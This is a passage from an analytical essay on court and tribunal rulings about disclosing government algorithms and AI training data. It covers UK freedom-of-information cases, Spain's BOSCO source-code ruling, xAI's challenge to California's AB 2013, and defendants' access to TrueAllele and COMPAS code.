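That worry was more acute in *Public Law Project*. The Home Office uses a model to decide which couples who have given notice to marry should be investigated for a sham marriage, meaning one entered into to get round immigration rules. The model marks each referral either red, for investigation, or green. In November 2020 Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked for documents about the model, including any equality impact assessment. It eventually learned three of the eight criteria: a registrar's observation of unusual behaviour, the number of trips the couple had taken together, and the difference in their ages. It wanted the other five, but not the weight given to each.

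The charity had some evidence of unequal treatment. A graph in the equality assessment showed that the model flagged 20% to 25% of couples in which one partner was Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian, compared with about 10% where one was Indian and 15% where one was Pakistani. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the tribunal that such a gap could have several causes. Past investigators might have looked harder at some nationalities, and a model trained on their findings would repeat the pattern. Sham marriages might also be more common in some groups. The list of inputs would help to tell whether the gap was justified, for instance by showing whether the Home Office could have used others that affected nationalities more equally.

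Joseph Tomlinson, a professor of public law, addressed the risk of cheating, relying partly on Cofone and Strandburg's argument that officials should ask which inputs a person can change and how hard that would be. A couple can't change the difference in their ages, one of the criteria already public, but they could take more holidays together, which is another. The Home Office had released both during the appeal, apparently without expecting much harm.

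The tribunal upheld the refusal. It had read the five criteria and found it "predictable" that people who understood them would adapt their behaviour or answers. It also cited the mosaic effect and said the Home Office was best placed to assess the harm, showing much more deference than the DWP received three years later. The published reasons do not discuss each criterion, even in general terms, so a reader can't tell how many of them a couple could fake.

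The First-tier Tribunal's reasoning on discrimination is hard to follow. It accepted that there would be some indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. But it held that the criteria would not help anyone understand or reduce it, because bias could also enter when a registrar refers a couple. Bias could enter there, but an investigator who suspects two sources of bias would normally want to examine both. The tribunal noted that the charity had shown a disparity without the criteria and could bring a separate legal challenge. It also suggested that individuals could use their right under data protection law to information about automated decisions. But that right is aimed mainly at decisions that no human takes, and the tribunal treated this process as not solely automated because officials investigate before anything is decided.

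The charity appealed again, but in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024) the Upper Tribunal rejected its arguments that the first panel had too little evidence, had been irrational or had given inadequate reasons. The Upper Tribunal reviews errors of law, so its decision means that the panel was entitled to reach its conclusion, though other judges might have reached a different one.

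### Refusing to say, and refusing to count

His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, went further than the Home Office by refusing to say whether it held the information requested. Thomas Elsbury runs a business that advises on tax relief for research and development. Clients had shown him letters from HMRC with American spellings, frequent dashes, and statements that did not match the facts of their cases. In December 2023 he asked HMRC whether the team that checks claims for this relief used large language models, and on what terms.

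HMRC replied that it held the information but would not release it, and upheld that refusal after an internal review. In September 2024, while the Commissioner was investigating, HMRC changed its position and said it should have neither confirmed nor denied holding the information. The Commissioner agreed, reasoning that uncertainty deters fraudsters by making them less confident. In *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the tribunal overturned that decision and said HMRC's reversal was "like trying to force the genie back in its bottle". It also found that HMRC had made submissions about fraud but offered no evidence, and that the Commissioner had given too much weight to an unsubstantiated risk.

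The tribunal thought secrecy itself might be doing harm. It accepted that the letters indicated the use of AI, that taxpayers feared their inventions would not stay confidential, and that this fear could discourage honest claims. Elsbury knew of small companies that had repaid relief of £5,000 to £10,000, with interest, to avoid a dispute with HMRC. This resembles the "price of opacity" that Ghalme and colleagues describe, in which people who can't see a rule act on a guess, and some lose out.

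The evidence was not especially strong. Spelling and punctuation are poor proof that a machine wrote a letter, and the tribunal relied on them partly because neither HMRC nor the Commissioner turned up to dispute them. The tribunal also thought that fear of the process might explain why annual claims had fallen from between 80,000 and 90,000 to 66,000. But those were the figures for 2022–23, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so AI letters can't account for much of the fall. The ruling is most useful on the burden of proof. An authority that wants to hide a system's existence has to show how admitting it would help someone cheat. Elsbury's victory was limited, because the First-tier Tribunal gave HMRC 35 working days to say what it held, and then either to supply it or to refuse again with reasons.

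An authority can also withhold its code without claiming that disclosure would be dangerous. Mr Lotz, who represented himself, asked the DWP in October 2024 how it decided which claimants would receive a notice to move to Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, and when. The department pointed him to public web pages, later gave a partial explanation, and then maintained that it held nothing more. The Commissioner accepted this. At the appeal hearing in April 2026, Lotz asked the tribunal to press the department, and the judge sent it a list of questions. Three separate teams turned out to hold relevant information, including the code that produced the list of claimants.

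Lotz still didn't get it. Under the Act a central government department may refuse a request that would cost more than £600 to answer, which at the official rate of £25 an hour allows 24 hours of work. In *Lotz v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the tribunal recorded how the department had spent its time on the judge's questions:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Working out which teams and systems to search | 4 |
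| Finding that more than 100 entries in its work-tracking tool were relevant | 14 |
| Locating and reviewing three key documents | 4.5 |
| Extracting and collating the information | 4 |
| Extracting the code in usable form (estimate) | 70 |

The first four tasks alone come to 26.5 hours, or £662.50. Lotz thought the DWP had inflated its 70-hour estimate, but the tribunal said that even a fraction of those hours would exceed the limit. It allowed the appeal because the Commissioner had been wrong about what the DWP held, but it did not require the DWP to do anything. By then the DWP had finished moving people to the new benefit.

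No one in the case argued that the selection rules would help a fraudster. The department had not kept its code and documents in a form it could hand over. If it had exported them when it launched the system, answering Lotz might have taken minutes. The cost limit can therefore reward poor record-keeping.

### BOSCO and a risk that all code shares

Spain's Supreme Court took a much stricter view of official warnings in the case of BOSCO, the electricity discount program. An electricity company enters an applicant's details, and the program checks government databases and returns a green or red flag, which the company has to follow. The company and the applicant learn the reason only if the program can't complete the check.

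In *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), Civio reported that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries received the discount. It blamed a complex application process, a faulty program and the lack of information about refusals. In September 2018 it had asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which it considered protected by copyright. Two lower courts upheld that exception and added security as a reason.

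The security argument relied on a report by the official in charge of information technology at the industry ministry, which runs BOSCO. The official warned that an attacker who studied the code might find a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the program's owner doesn't yet know about. Antivirus software and the usual repairs would be useless against it, because their makers wouldn't know about it either. The attacker would have time to read or alter data on applicants' incomes, disabilities and experience of domestic violence, try other government databases, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre, which advises on the security of government systems, added that revealing source code objectively makes a program's vulnerabilities more severe.

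In *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), the Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) used that last point against the state. It could not reopen the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried some risk, but it could decide whether the risk justified a refusal. The court reasoned that if releasing any program's code carries this danger, accepting the danger as sufficient grounds for refusal would mean that nobody could ever obtain code from the state. The legislature had not created such an absolute exception. Spanish law requires an authority to justify each refusal, keep it proportionate and weigh it against the interest in access, and the lower court had done no weighing.

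The court then did the weighing itself. It found that the state had not described the risks in enough detail, and that they concerned one narrow program that the state's own lawyers called merely auxiliary. The code contained no personal data. Publishing the code could also make the program safer, since officials have a reason to write code carefully if they expect outsiders to read it, and outsiders may find flaws early. Spain had already published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, and had not treated the risks as a reason to withhold it.

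That reasoning is persuasive against a general refusal, though it doesn't remove the danger. Radar COVID shows that a state can publish sensitive code, but older programs may not all be ready to publish. A ministry may need a short delay to repair the worst flaws first, but nothing like the seven years Civio spent trying to get the code.

### Why a description was not enough

The state argued that Civio already had what it needed. The ministry had handed over a "functional analysis", which explained what the program was supposed to do, and a set of test cases that showed how it would treat typical applicants. The trial court thought these documents showed how the system worked and whether it worked correctly.

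The Tribunal Supremo disagreed. A program can depart from even an accurate description of what it should do, and only the code would let Civio check exactly whether the instructions matched the legal conditions for the discount. This check was especially important because BOSCO gives no reasons, which leaves applicants little basis for a complaint, and because an automatic error is repeated for everyone in the same position. Civio told the court it had found two errors, which affected widows and large families, and argued that the code would show whether there were others.

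The court rejected Civio's argument that BOSCO's code was in effect a regulation and so had no copyright. Boix Palop makes a similar argument in the academic debate. The court held that BOSCO was an ordinary computer program, to which copyright applies. But it thought the state's copyright deserved much less weight than a company's. A company may need copyright to recover its investment, but the state had written BOSCO for a public purpose, because the law required it to.

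The court thought any remaining harm could be reduced by conditions such as a ban on sharing the code or using it for other purposes without permission, a signed undertaking, or a duty of confidentiality. It mentioned these while discussing copyright, not security, and attached none of them to its final order. The order gave Civio access to the whole code, although Civio had offered to accept only the part that makes the decision.

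In *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard*, which introduces an English translation of the judgment, Civio celebrated the ruling and read it as requiring transparency for any public algorithm that affects people's rights. The court did say that such systems call for transparency, but only that this may sometimes require access to source code. Other agencies can still argue that their programs are different. In August 2026, Vink reported in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio was preparing new requests, with social security and employment services among its priorities, and would cite the judgment against administrations that refused to comply.

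### Different systems, different laws

The Spanish and British rulings differ partly because the systems do. The conditions for the electricity discount are in a public decree, so if BOSCO's code applies them correctly, an applicant would learn nothing new about how to qualify by reading it. Any other rule in the code would be an error the public ought to know about. The DWP and Home Office systems select people to investigate, and a person can benefit from knowing in advance who will be selected. The Spanish court was dealing with the risk of an attack on a database, while the British tribunals dealt mostly with the risk that people would change their claims, answers or targets.

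The law also explains part of the difference between the Spanish and British rulings. The Tribunal Supremo treated access to public information as a constitutional right and read the exceptions narrowly. British law has no explicit presumption in favour of disclosure, although information should be released if the arguments for and against are evenly balanced. The British rule against attaching conditions to disclosure is probably more important. A Spanish court can consider giving code to a watchdog that promises not to share it, but the British tribunal could not give Public Law Project the five criteria on the same terms, even if it trusted the charity completely. Parliament could change that by letting tribunals order confidential access for a qualified researcher, though the charity would then be unable to tell the affected couples what it had found.

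The courts also differed on whether other bodies provided enough oversight. In *Hurfurt* and *Public Law Project*, the British tribunals treated regulators, auditors and the courts as alternatives to disclosure. The Spanish court gave extra weight to disclosure because Spain had no independent authority to ensure that such programs worked correctly. Without one, people who wanted to check a program without suing depended on seeing its code. Both approaches follow the sensible principle that the public needs to see more when nobody else is checking, but it is hard to decide what counts as checking. Spain did have a data protection agency, which had ruled in 2024 that BOSCO makes automated decisions about individuals, but the court evidently did not think that this amounted to supervising whether the program applied the law correctly.

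By that standard, the British tribunals would have had to ask whether the Commissioner or the auditors had tested the DWP's models for errors and unequal treatment. A Spanish court might well also have asked for something more specific than the "common sense" argument about criminals, which applies to every anti-fraud system, just as the cryptologists' warning applied to all code.

The public parts of the British judgments identify no fraudster who used information released under the Act. This offers only limited reassurance, because the authorities had released little that a fraudster could use.

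### An American formula and a Dutch model

American law gives agencies that look for cheating a stronger position. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts law enforcement techniques and guidelines whose release could reasonably be expected to risk helping people break the law, and this exemption has no public interest test. In *Buckner v. Internal Revenue Service* (1998), a federal court in Indiana let the tax authority withhold old scores from the secret formula that picks returns for audit. The court thought the scores' age made no difference because the authority still used the same method.

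Rotterdam, by contrast, handed over a machine-learning model it had used to rank welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Journalists from *WIRED* and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, had requested it under Dutch freedom of information law. The city released it when faced with the prospect of a court case, so no judge had to rule on the danger of disclosure. The journalists ran profiles through the model, which had 315 inputs, and reported in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) that it gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and those who spoke poor Dutch.

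The release could not have helped anyone cheat, because the city had stopped using the model in 2021. It therefore doesn't show what would happen if an agency published a model still in use. It does suggest that the security argument for secrecy should no longer apply once a system is retired, unless a successor relies on the same inputs.

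## Does disclosure destroy commercial value? Rulings on forced publication

The agencies in those cases mostly feared cheats and intruders. Companies that resist publication are more afraid of rivals, and the main test of that fear is now *xAI v. Bonta*. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, is asking the federal courts to stop California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, from enforcing a law that requires AI developers to publish descriptions of their training data.

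California enacted the law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, a developer must post documentation on its website before making a generative AI system available to Californians, even for free. The requirement covers systems released since 1 January 2022. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering twelve topics. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that these include who supplied or owns the data, how much there is, whether copyright protects any of it, whether it contains personal information, how the developer cleaned it, and when the developer collected it. Systems used solely for security, flying aircraft or national defence are exempt.

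California's AB 2013 does not require developers to publish their data, code or weights. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing will find at most a source and a range of dates to check, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law.

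### The property claim

In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argues that a model is only as good as its data, so developers compete to find sources that others have missed. For example, every developer might use court websites to train a legal model, but one that also found a less obvious archive or assembled a collection of briefs would have a better model. A rival that learned of the archive could acquire it too. xAI also argues that disclosing the size of its datasets would show rivals how much they lack, and that disclosing its cleaning methods would show what it thinks is worth keeping. The company says it restricts access to its datasets and binds its staff to secrecy, the "reasonable steps" that trade secret law requires.

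xAI then argues that publication would take its property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and AB 2013 offers none. The claim has two versions. A per se taking is an outright appropriation, as when the state builds a road across someone's land. xAI says that the essence of a trade secret is the right to keep others out, and that forced publication ends that right completely. A regulatory taking is a rule that leaves the owner in possession but goes too far. Courts decide whether it does by weighing the economic damage, the character of the government's action, and what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested.

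Monsanto spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental studies of its pesticides, and had to submit the studies to the Environmental Protection Agency to get permission to sell the pesticides. Congress later allowed the agency to publish much of this data and to use it when considering competitors' applications. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that a company does not give up that property merely by handing the data to a regulator. But whether disclosure amounted to a taking depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each study.

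| Date of submission | What the law then promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes, unless the company received adequate compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | Limited protection, with disclosure rules already in force | No |

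In the last period, Monsanto knew the terms and could decide whether to accept them in exchange for a licence to sell. In the first period, a general law against officials leaking trade secrets was not enough to create a reasonable expectation of secrecy.

The table does not settle xAI's case, because xAI's data doesn't fit neatly into it. The company began developing models in spring 2023, before AB 2013 was introduced in January 2024. It relied on ordinary trade secret law, and California had given it no specific promise about training data, so its early models resemble Monsanto's first period. But Monsanto had voluntarily handed over its studies in return for a licence, while xAI had handed over nothing. xAI's position is much weaker for Grok 4, released in July 2025, because by then it knew the law was coming and chose to sell in California anyway. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets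 Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, also thinks the state's argument about voluntary trade is much weaker for past releases, since a company can't now withdraw from a market it entered in 2023.

Hattingh knows of no successful per se takings claim over a trade secret, but a regulatory takings claim succeeded in 2002, when a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law. The law required tobacco companies to give the state each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish. xAI relies on that decision, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, and quotes the view that a state must show more than "a possible beneficial effect" before it destroys valuable secrets. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a list of one brand's ingredients is close to a recipe, while a high-level summary of training data is not. Hattingh notes that a company with a new way of filtering data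 could disclose that it filters data without describing the method.

### "Generalizations and hypotheticals"

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's challenge continues. He accepted that xAI could sue, because it had published only a limited summary and the state would not rule out enforcement, and that datasets could be trade secrets. But a company that asks a court to protect a trade secret has to identify it precisely enough to distinguish it from common knowledge in the field, and xAI had described the industry rather than itself. According to PPC Land, the complaint conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and did not allege that xAI had a unique dataset, a collection significantly larger or smaller than its competitors', or distinctive cleaning methods. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California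 AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's objection to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

xAI could fairly reply that it can't describe a secret in a public lawsuit without destroying it. But American courts have long let companies file such details under seal, so that only the judge and the other side's lawyers read them. A company that names its special dataset to a judge in confidence takes very little risk, and if it won't do so, the judge has no way to tell a valuable secret from an ordinary one. The ruling leaves xAI free to come back with specific evidence.

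xAI's free speech claim came closer to succeeding. xAI argued that the law forced it to speak and so had to pass strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. Judge Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and applied a less demanding test. Under that test, the state must show that the law directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. xAI's claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary "strained credulity", in PPC Land's account, but the judge thought the evidence on whether the law went too far was still thin. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, which falls short of the likelihood that an injunction requires.

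xAI also called the law too vague to obey, since a developer can't tell whether a high-level summary means 100 words or 100 pages. The judge noted that the company had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint.

The company appealed, and three Ninth Circuit judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that they had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force. xAI argued in writing that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. California replied that the company had still not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief in support of the law, which urges courts to apply a relaxed test to rules that require accurate facts about commercial products. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its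 power to demand information would end. That worry is reasonable because the statute's list of topics is expressly incomplete. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so a decision for either side may leave the property question open.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, warns that the free speech argument has much broader implications than the property argument. If courts accepted the free speech argument, they might have to reconsider disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection. A ruling for xAI on property grounds would probably have narrower effects, because a legislature could avoid the problem by letting companies redact trade secrets, as a separate California law on catastrophic risks already does.

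### What the companies have published

The first summaries make xAI's fears look exaggerated, but they also make the law look weak. OpenAI answers all of AB 2013's questions, for every system it offers, in about 250 words. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (text or images that a model generated), but names no datasets.

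The European Union's AI Act also requires a public summary, and a competitor learns more from the form OpenAI completed under that law than from the California text. The table compares the California text with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Topic | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Named public sources | None | Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages |
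| Size | "Trillions of tokens" | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Dates | Collection began in about 2018 | Crawled material dates from about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Synthetic data | Used | Made with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other unnamed models |
| Websites crawled | Not covered | Categories such as patent archives and government sites |

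The dates are hard to reconcile. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the older European material presumably came from someone else's archive. According to the California text, the datasets were first used in 2021, but the company released GPT-3 in 2020, so that date may refer only to systems the law covers. The European form calls for the most relevant domain names, and OpenAI gave categories instead. Even when a form calls for specific information, a company can withhold the detail that would help a rival most.

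xAI put its California disclosure inside a document mainly about catastrophic risk, the xAI (2025) *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. It names broad groups such as public internet data and material from third parties. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), prepared for Europe, is hardly more revealing. Where the form asks for a list of large public datasets, the company describes the primary source as publicly available material from the internet. A later version, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6*, mentions licensed images, work bought from creators, and datasets made specially for training. Whatever xAI has published in Europe is no longer secret in California, so its remaining claim has to concern something more specific.

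Anthropic has also complied. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* found the word "[DRAFT]" in the title of the company's file and argues, based on a detection program's result, that a machine wrote the file. Detection programs make mistakes, and a machine-written summary could still be accurate, but the title suggests that nobody spent long on it. Anthropic's separate privacy document, *Model Training Notice*, lists general sources much like OpenAI's, including data the company buys and conversations that users have allowed it to use.

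The law firm Goodwin expects other developers to copy these first summaries (*California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, 2026). Sokhansanj adds that if the attorney general treats them as sufficient, xAI will have to explain why its own summary would reveal more than its competitors' did. The state also faces a tradeoff, because accepting vaguer summaries makes the law easier to defend in court but means people learn less from it.

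Hattingh argues that more detail about training data would be useful. The dates of the data can show where a model's knowledge stops, and the sources can help people judge its biases. The sources can also show whether a model has trained on its test questions, which weakens xAI's argument that customers should judge a model by its test results alone. Hattingh concedes that disclosure to regulators alone might serve part of the public's interest.

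### Secrets already in a government's files

AB 2013 requires companies to publish information themselves. More often, a government already holds a company's information and a member of the public asks for it. The US Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets, as well as "commercial or financial information" obtained from a person that is privileged or confidential. For 45 years, most courts followed a 1974 decision that required an agency claiming information was "confidential" to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

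The Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each store took in food stamps every year. The trial judge heard evidence on how competitors could use the figures, found that disclosure might cause some harm but not substantial harm, and ruled for the newspaper. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Three justices partly dissented and would still have required genuine harm.

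In the benefits example, a federal agency under the old test would have had to explain how a rival could profit from the vendor's error rates. Under the new test, it might need to show only that the vendor never publishes them and that the agency promised to keep them confidential. A secrecy clause in the contract is strong evidence for withholding them. Congress had reduced this risk in 2016 by forbidding agencies to withhold information unless they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or another law prohibits disclosure. The newspaper's request was too old for that rule to apply. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York read the rule as requiring some harm to the company's commercial interests, which restores part of the old inquiry.

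A case about the Boeing 737 MAX shows how the new test applies to an automated system. After two crashes killed 346 people, the campaign group Flyers Rights asked the Federal Aviation Administration for the documents behind its decision to let the aircraft fly again, so that independent experts could check the repair. The documents covered changes to the plane, including to MCAS, the program that had repeatedly pushed the crashed planes' noses down. The agency withheld Boeing's technical material, and in 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. The court found that Boeing kept such information private, that the agency had assured it of confidentiality, and that officials' public promises of transparency did not cancel that assurance. The public therefore had to rely on the same regulator that had approved the original design. MCAS was a conventional control program,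 not a learned model, but the court's reasoning would apply to both.

British law also protects information given in confidence, under section 41 of the Freedom of Information Act. The authority must have obtained the information from someone else, who must be able to sue successfully if the authority discloses it. English courts traditionally ask whether the information is really confidential, whether the recipient accepted a duty to keep it confidential, and whether disclosure would harm the person who confided it. The exemption is absolute, so the Act's own public interest test does not apply. Tribunals still consider the public interest, because a strong enough one is a defence to a claim for breach of confidence, but the person who wants disclosure starts at a disadvantage.

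The first condition limits what a secrecy clause can do. In 2006 a tribunal ruled that Derry City Council could not use section 41 to withhold its agreement with Ryanair, because the council had negotiated the terms with the airline rather than simply obtained them from it. By the same reasoning, the benefits vendor's source code could qualify as information given in confidence. The contract's price and terms usually could not, and neither could the threshold of 70, which the agency chose itself.

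Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, went much further in 2019, in a case brought by teachers against the algorithm that assigned them to schools. It held that companies supplying software for the exercise of public power accept the transparency this requires, so they cannot rely on commercial confidentiality. The Spanish court similarly refused to let copyright keep BOSCO's code secret. The Italian rule is sound for future contracts, because vendors can raise their price to cover the risk or decline to bid, but it is harsher on vendors that signed under a promise of secrecy. *Monsanto* suggests a compromise, in which the state compensates vendors when it discloses secrets it had promised to protect.

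### The search for a loss

These rulings seldom tested whether a disclosure had harmed a company. The judges in *xAI v. Bonta* are predicting harm from publication that has not happened in the form xAI fears. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* quotes xAI's prediction that OpenAI would "almost certainly acquire" any important dataset it learned xAI was using. This is plausible, as is xAI doing the same with OpenAI's datasets, but xAI's motion gives no example of a rival doing so.

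Copyright suits offer better evidence, because authors, artists and publishers have made AI developers show their training data to opposing lawyers. xAI cites the orders in these cases as proof that the data is valuable. It cites one from *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a suit by authors, and another from a suit against Stability AI, in which a judge wrote that disclosing training data "raises serious competitive concerns". The orders are weaker proof than xAI suggests, because the two sides often agree on them and a judge can sign one without deciding whether anything it covers is a trade secret.

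The copyright suits against OpenAI show a way to disclose training data without publishing it. In the suit brought by book authors, OpenAI agreed to let the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts read the data at its San Francisco office, under restrictions like those in the Northern District of California's template for source code. They had to leave their phones outside but could take notes. There seems to be no public report of training data reaching a competitor from such a room. The best-known loss affected a plaintiff. In November 2024 lawyers for *The New York Times* told a court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from a machine on which the newspaper's team had been examining the data, so the team had to redo some of its work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI disputed their account.

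Inspection also depends on what the developer discloses. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge called the idea that it had used no others "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

Disclosure in these suits has cost developers money, though not through competition. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors, after evidence in the case showed that it had downloaded millions of pirated books. Companies have good reason to fear such disclosures, but trade secret law protects the value of being ahead of competitors, and having to compensate people whose rights a company infringed does not reduce that value.

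Training information has also leaked by accident. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly made by the data contractor Surge AI, of websites that workers should use or avoid when helping to improve Claude. Anyone could open it until a journalist raised the matter. The spreadsheet named individual sites, which is far more detail than OpenAI or xAI has disclosed under AB 2013, yet the report identifies no rival that used the list and no customer that Anthropic lost. This is only weak evidence that the leak did no commercial harm, because a rival that had copied the list would be unlikely to announce it.

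Departing employees are a more familiar route for secrets, and xAI sued OpenAI for trade secret theft over eight employees who had moved there. A judge dismissed the case in February 2026 and again after xAI revised it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports her reasoning that asking new recruits about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal. She ruled only that xAI had not alleged enough to show theft, which leaves open whether OpenAI learned anything from the employees.

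No court in these cases has found that publishing training data, or showing it to opposing lawyers, caused a developer to lose a sale. That could change. Suppose xAI discloses in January that it trains on a particular archive of legal briefs. By July a rival's score on legal tests has risen from 60 to 75, while its score on medical tests, for which xAI named no source, has risen from 60 to 70. General progress probably accounts for ten points of the fifteen-point legal gain, which leaves at most five for the disclosure. Those five would count against the law only if the rival had bought the archive after January because of what xAI published. The archive's owner would have a record of the enquiry, and a court could order the rival to produce its emails under a protective order. xAI would then have to show that customers left, perhaps from a buyer's written reasons for choosing the rival's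 legal model.

The same evidence would be easier to collect in the benefits vendor's case, because public agencies keep records of their tenders. If the vendor says publishing its error rates would lose it business, it can point to a contract it lost after an earlier publication. A contract lost because the error rates were high would not count, since the investment argument doesn't cover a product's failures.

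## Can a defendant challenge a proprietary tool without its code?

A judge can order a company to produce its code, just as a judge can order it to produce emails, and a defendant who may go to prison because of a program's output has a strong reason to ask for it. American police and prosecutors use private companies' software to interpret DNA, measure alcohol in breath, suggest names for faces on video and predict who will reoffend. Vendors often answer a request for the code by claiming a trade secret privilege, a rule of evidence that lets the owner of a secret refuse to produce it even when it is relevant to the case. This privilege is separate from the law that protects companies against theft of their secrets. California's evidence code grants it unless it would conceal fraud or cause injustice. Congress left a proposed trade secret privilege out of the Federal Rules of Evidence in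 1975, so federal judges decide case by case how much protection a secret deserves.

The Constitution gives the defendant limited help. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, prosecutors must hand over important evidence that favours the accused, including evidence that casts doubt on their own witnesses. But the duty covers only what the prosecution and those working with it possess, and police who buy a program seldom have its code. *The Missing Algorithm*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that courts also hold programs to a lower standard than people. A federal appeals court found a *Brady* violation when a prosecutor hid that a witness had identified different suspects, but a Florida court in 2018 found none when a prosecutor failed to disclose the other possible matches from a facial recognition search.

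### Courts that did without the code

Martell Chubbs was charged in California with a 1977 murder. Prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, the DNA program that Cybergenetics sells, and Chubbs asked for its source code. The trial judge ordered the company to produce the code and excluded the results when it refused. In January 2015 an appeals court reversed that decision in *People v. Chubbs*. It held that the code was a trade secret and that Chubbs, who had already received a good deal of information about the program's methods and assumptions, had not shown specifically why he also needed the code. Without that showing, he could not get the code even under a protective order.

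This test requires a defendant to explain what the code would reveal before seeing it, but someone who suspects an ordinary programming mistake can't say which line it is on.

In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court considered the same program in the appeal of John Wakefield, whom a jury had convicted of strangling a man. Under the *Frye* test, named after a 1923 case, New York admits a new scientific technique if the relevant experts generally accept it. The court thought Cybergenetics did not have to disclose the code to pass that test, because published validation studies had already persuaded the experts. It acknowledged the concern that the program's developer had taken part in many of the studies, but found the evidence of acceptance strong enough. Wakefield also argued that the program was in effect a witness against him, and that he had a constitutional right to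 confront it. The court replied that the witness was Perlin, and that Wakefield's lawyer had cross-examined him.

*State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin, 2016) concerned COMPAS, the risk score that also troubled Rodríguez's parole board. A judge who had seen Eric Loomis's high scores sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not test the scores' accuracy while the company kept its method secret. The state's Supreme Court answered that he could check the information behind them, which came from his criminal record and his own answers to a questionnaire, and that the company had published a guide to the tool. The court told judges not to let a score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required a written warning that the company kept the weights secret, that nobody had finished validating the tool on Wisconsin's offenders, and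 that some studies had questioned its treatment of minorities.

Loomis could correct a wrong number of past arrests by checking the inputs, but that wouldn't show him if the formula gave each arrest three times the weight it should. Vendors say testing can reveal such an error without the code, but the court acknowledged that the relevant testing in Wisconsin was incomplete. *Loomis* is therefore harder to defend than *Wakefield*, where the judges at least had studies to rely on.

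### Code under a protective order

The strongest ruling for access also concerned TrueAllele. In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and another man, and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's path. Analysts using conventional methods tied Pickett to the mask but could not interpret the DNA on the gun, while TrueAllele linked him to both.

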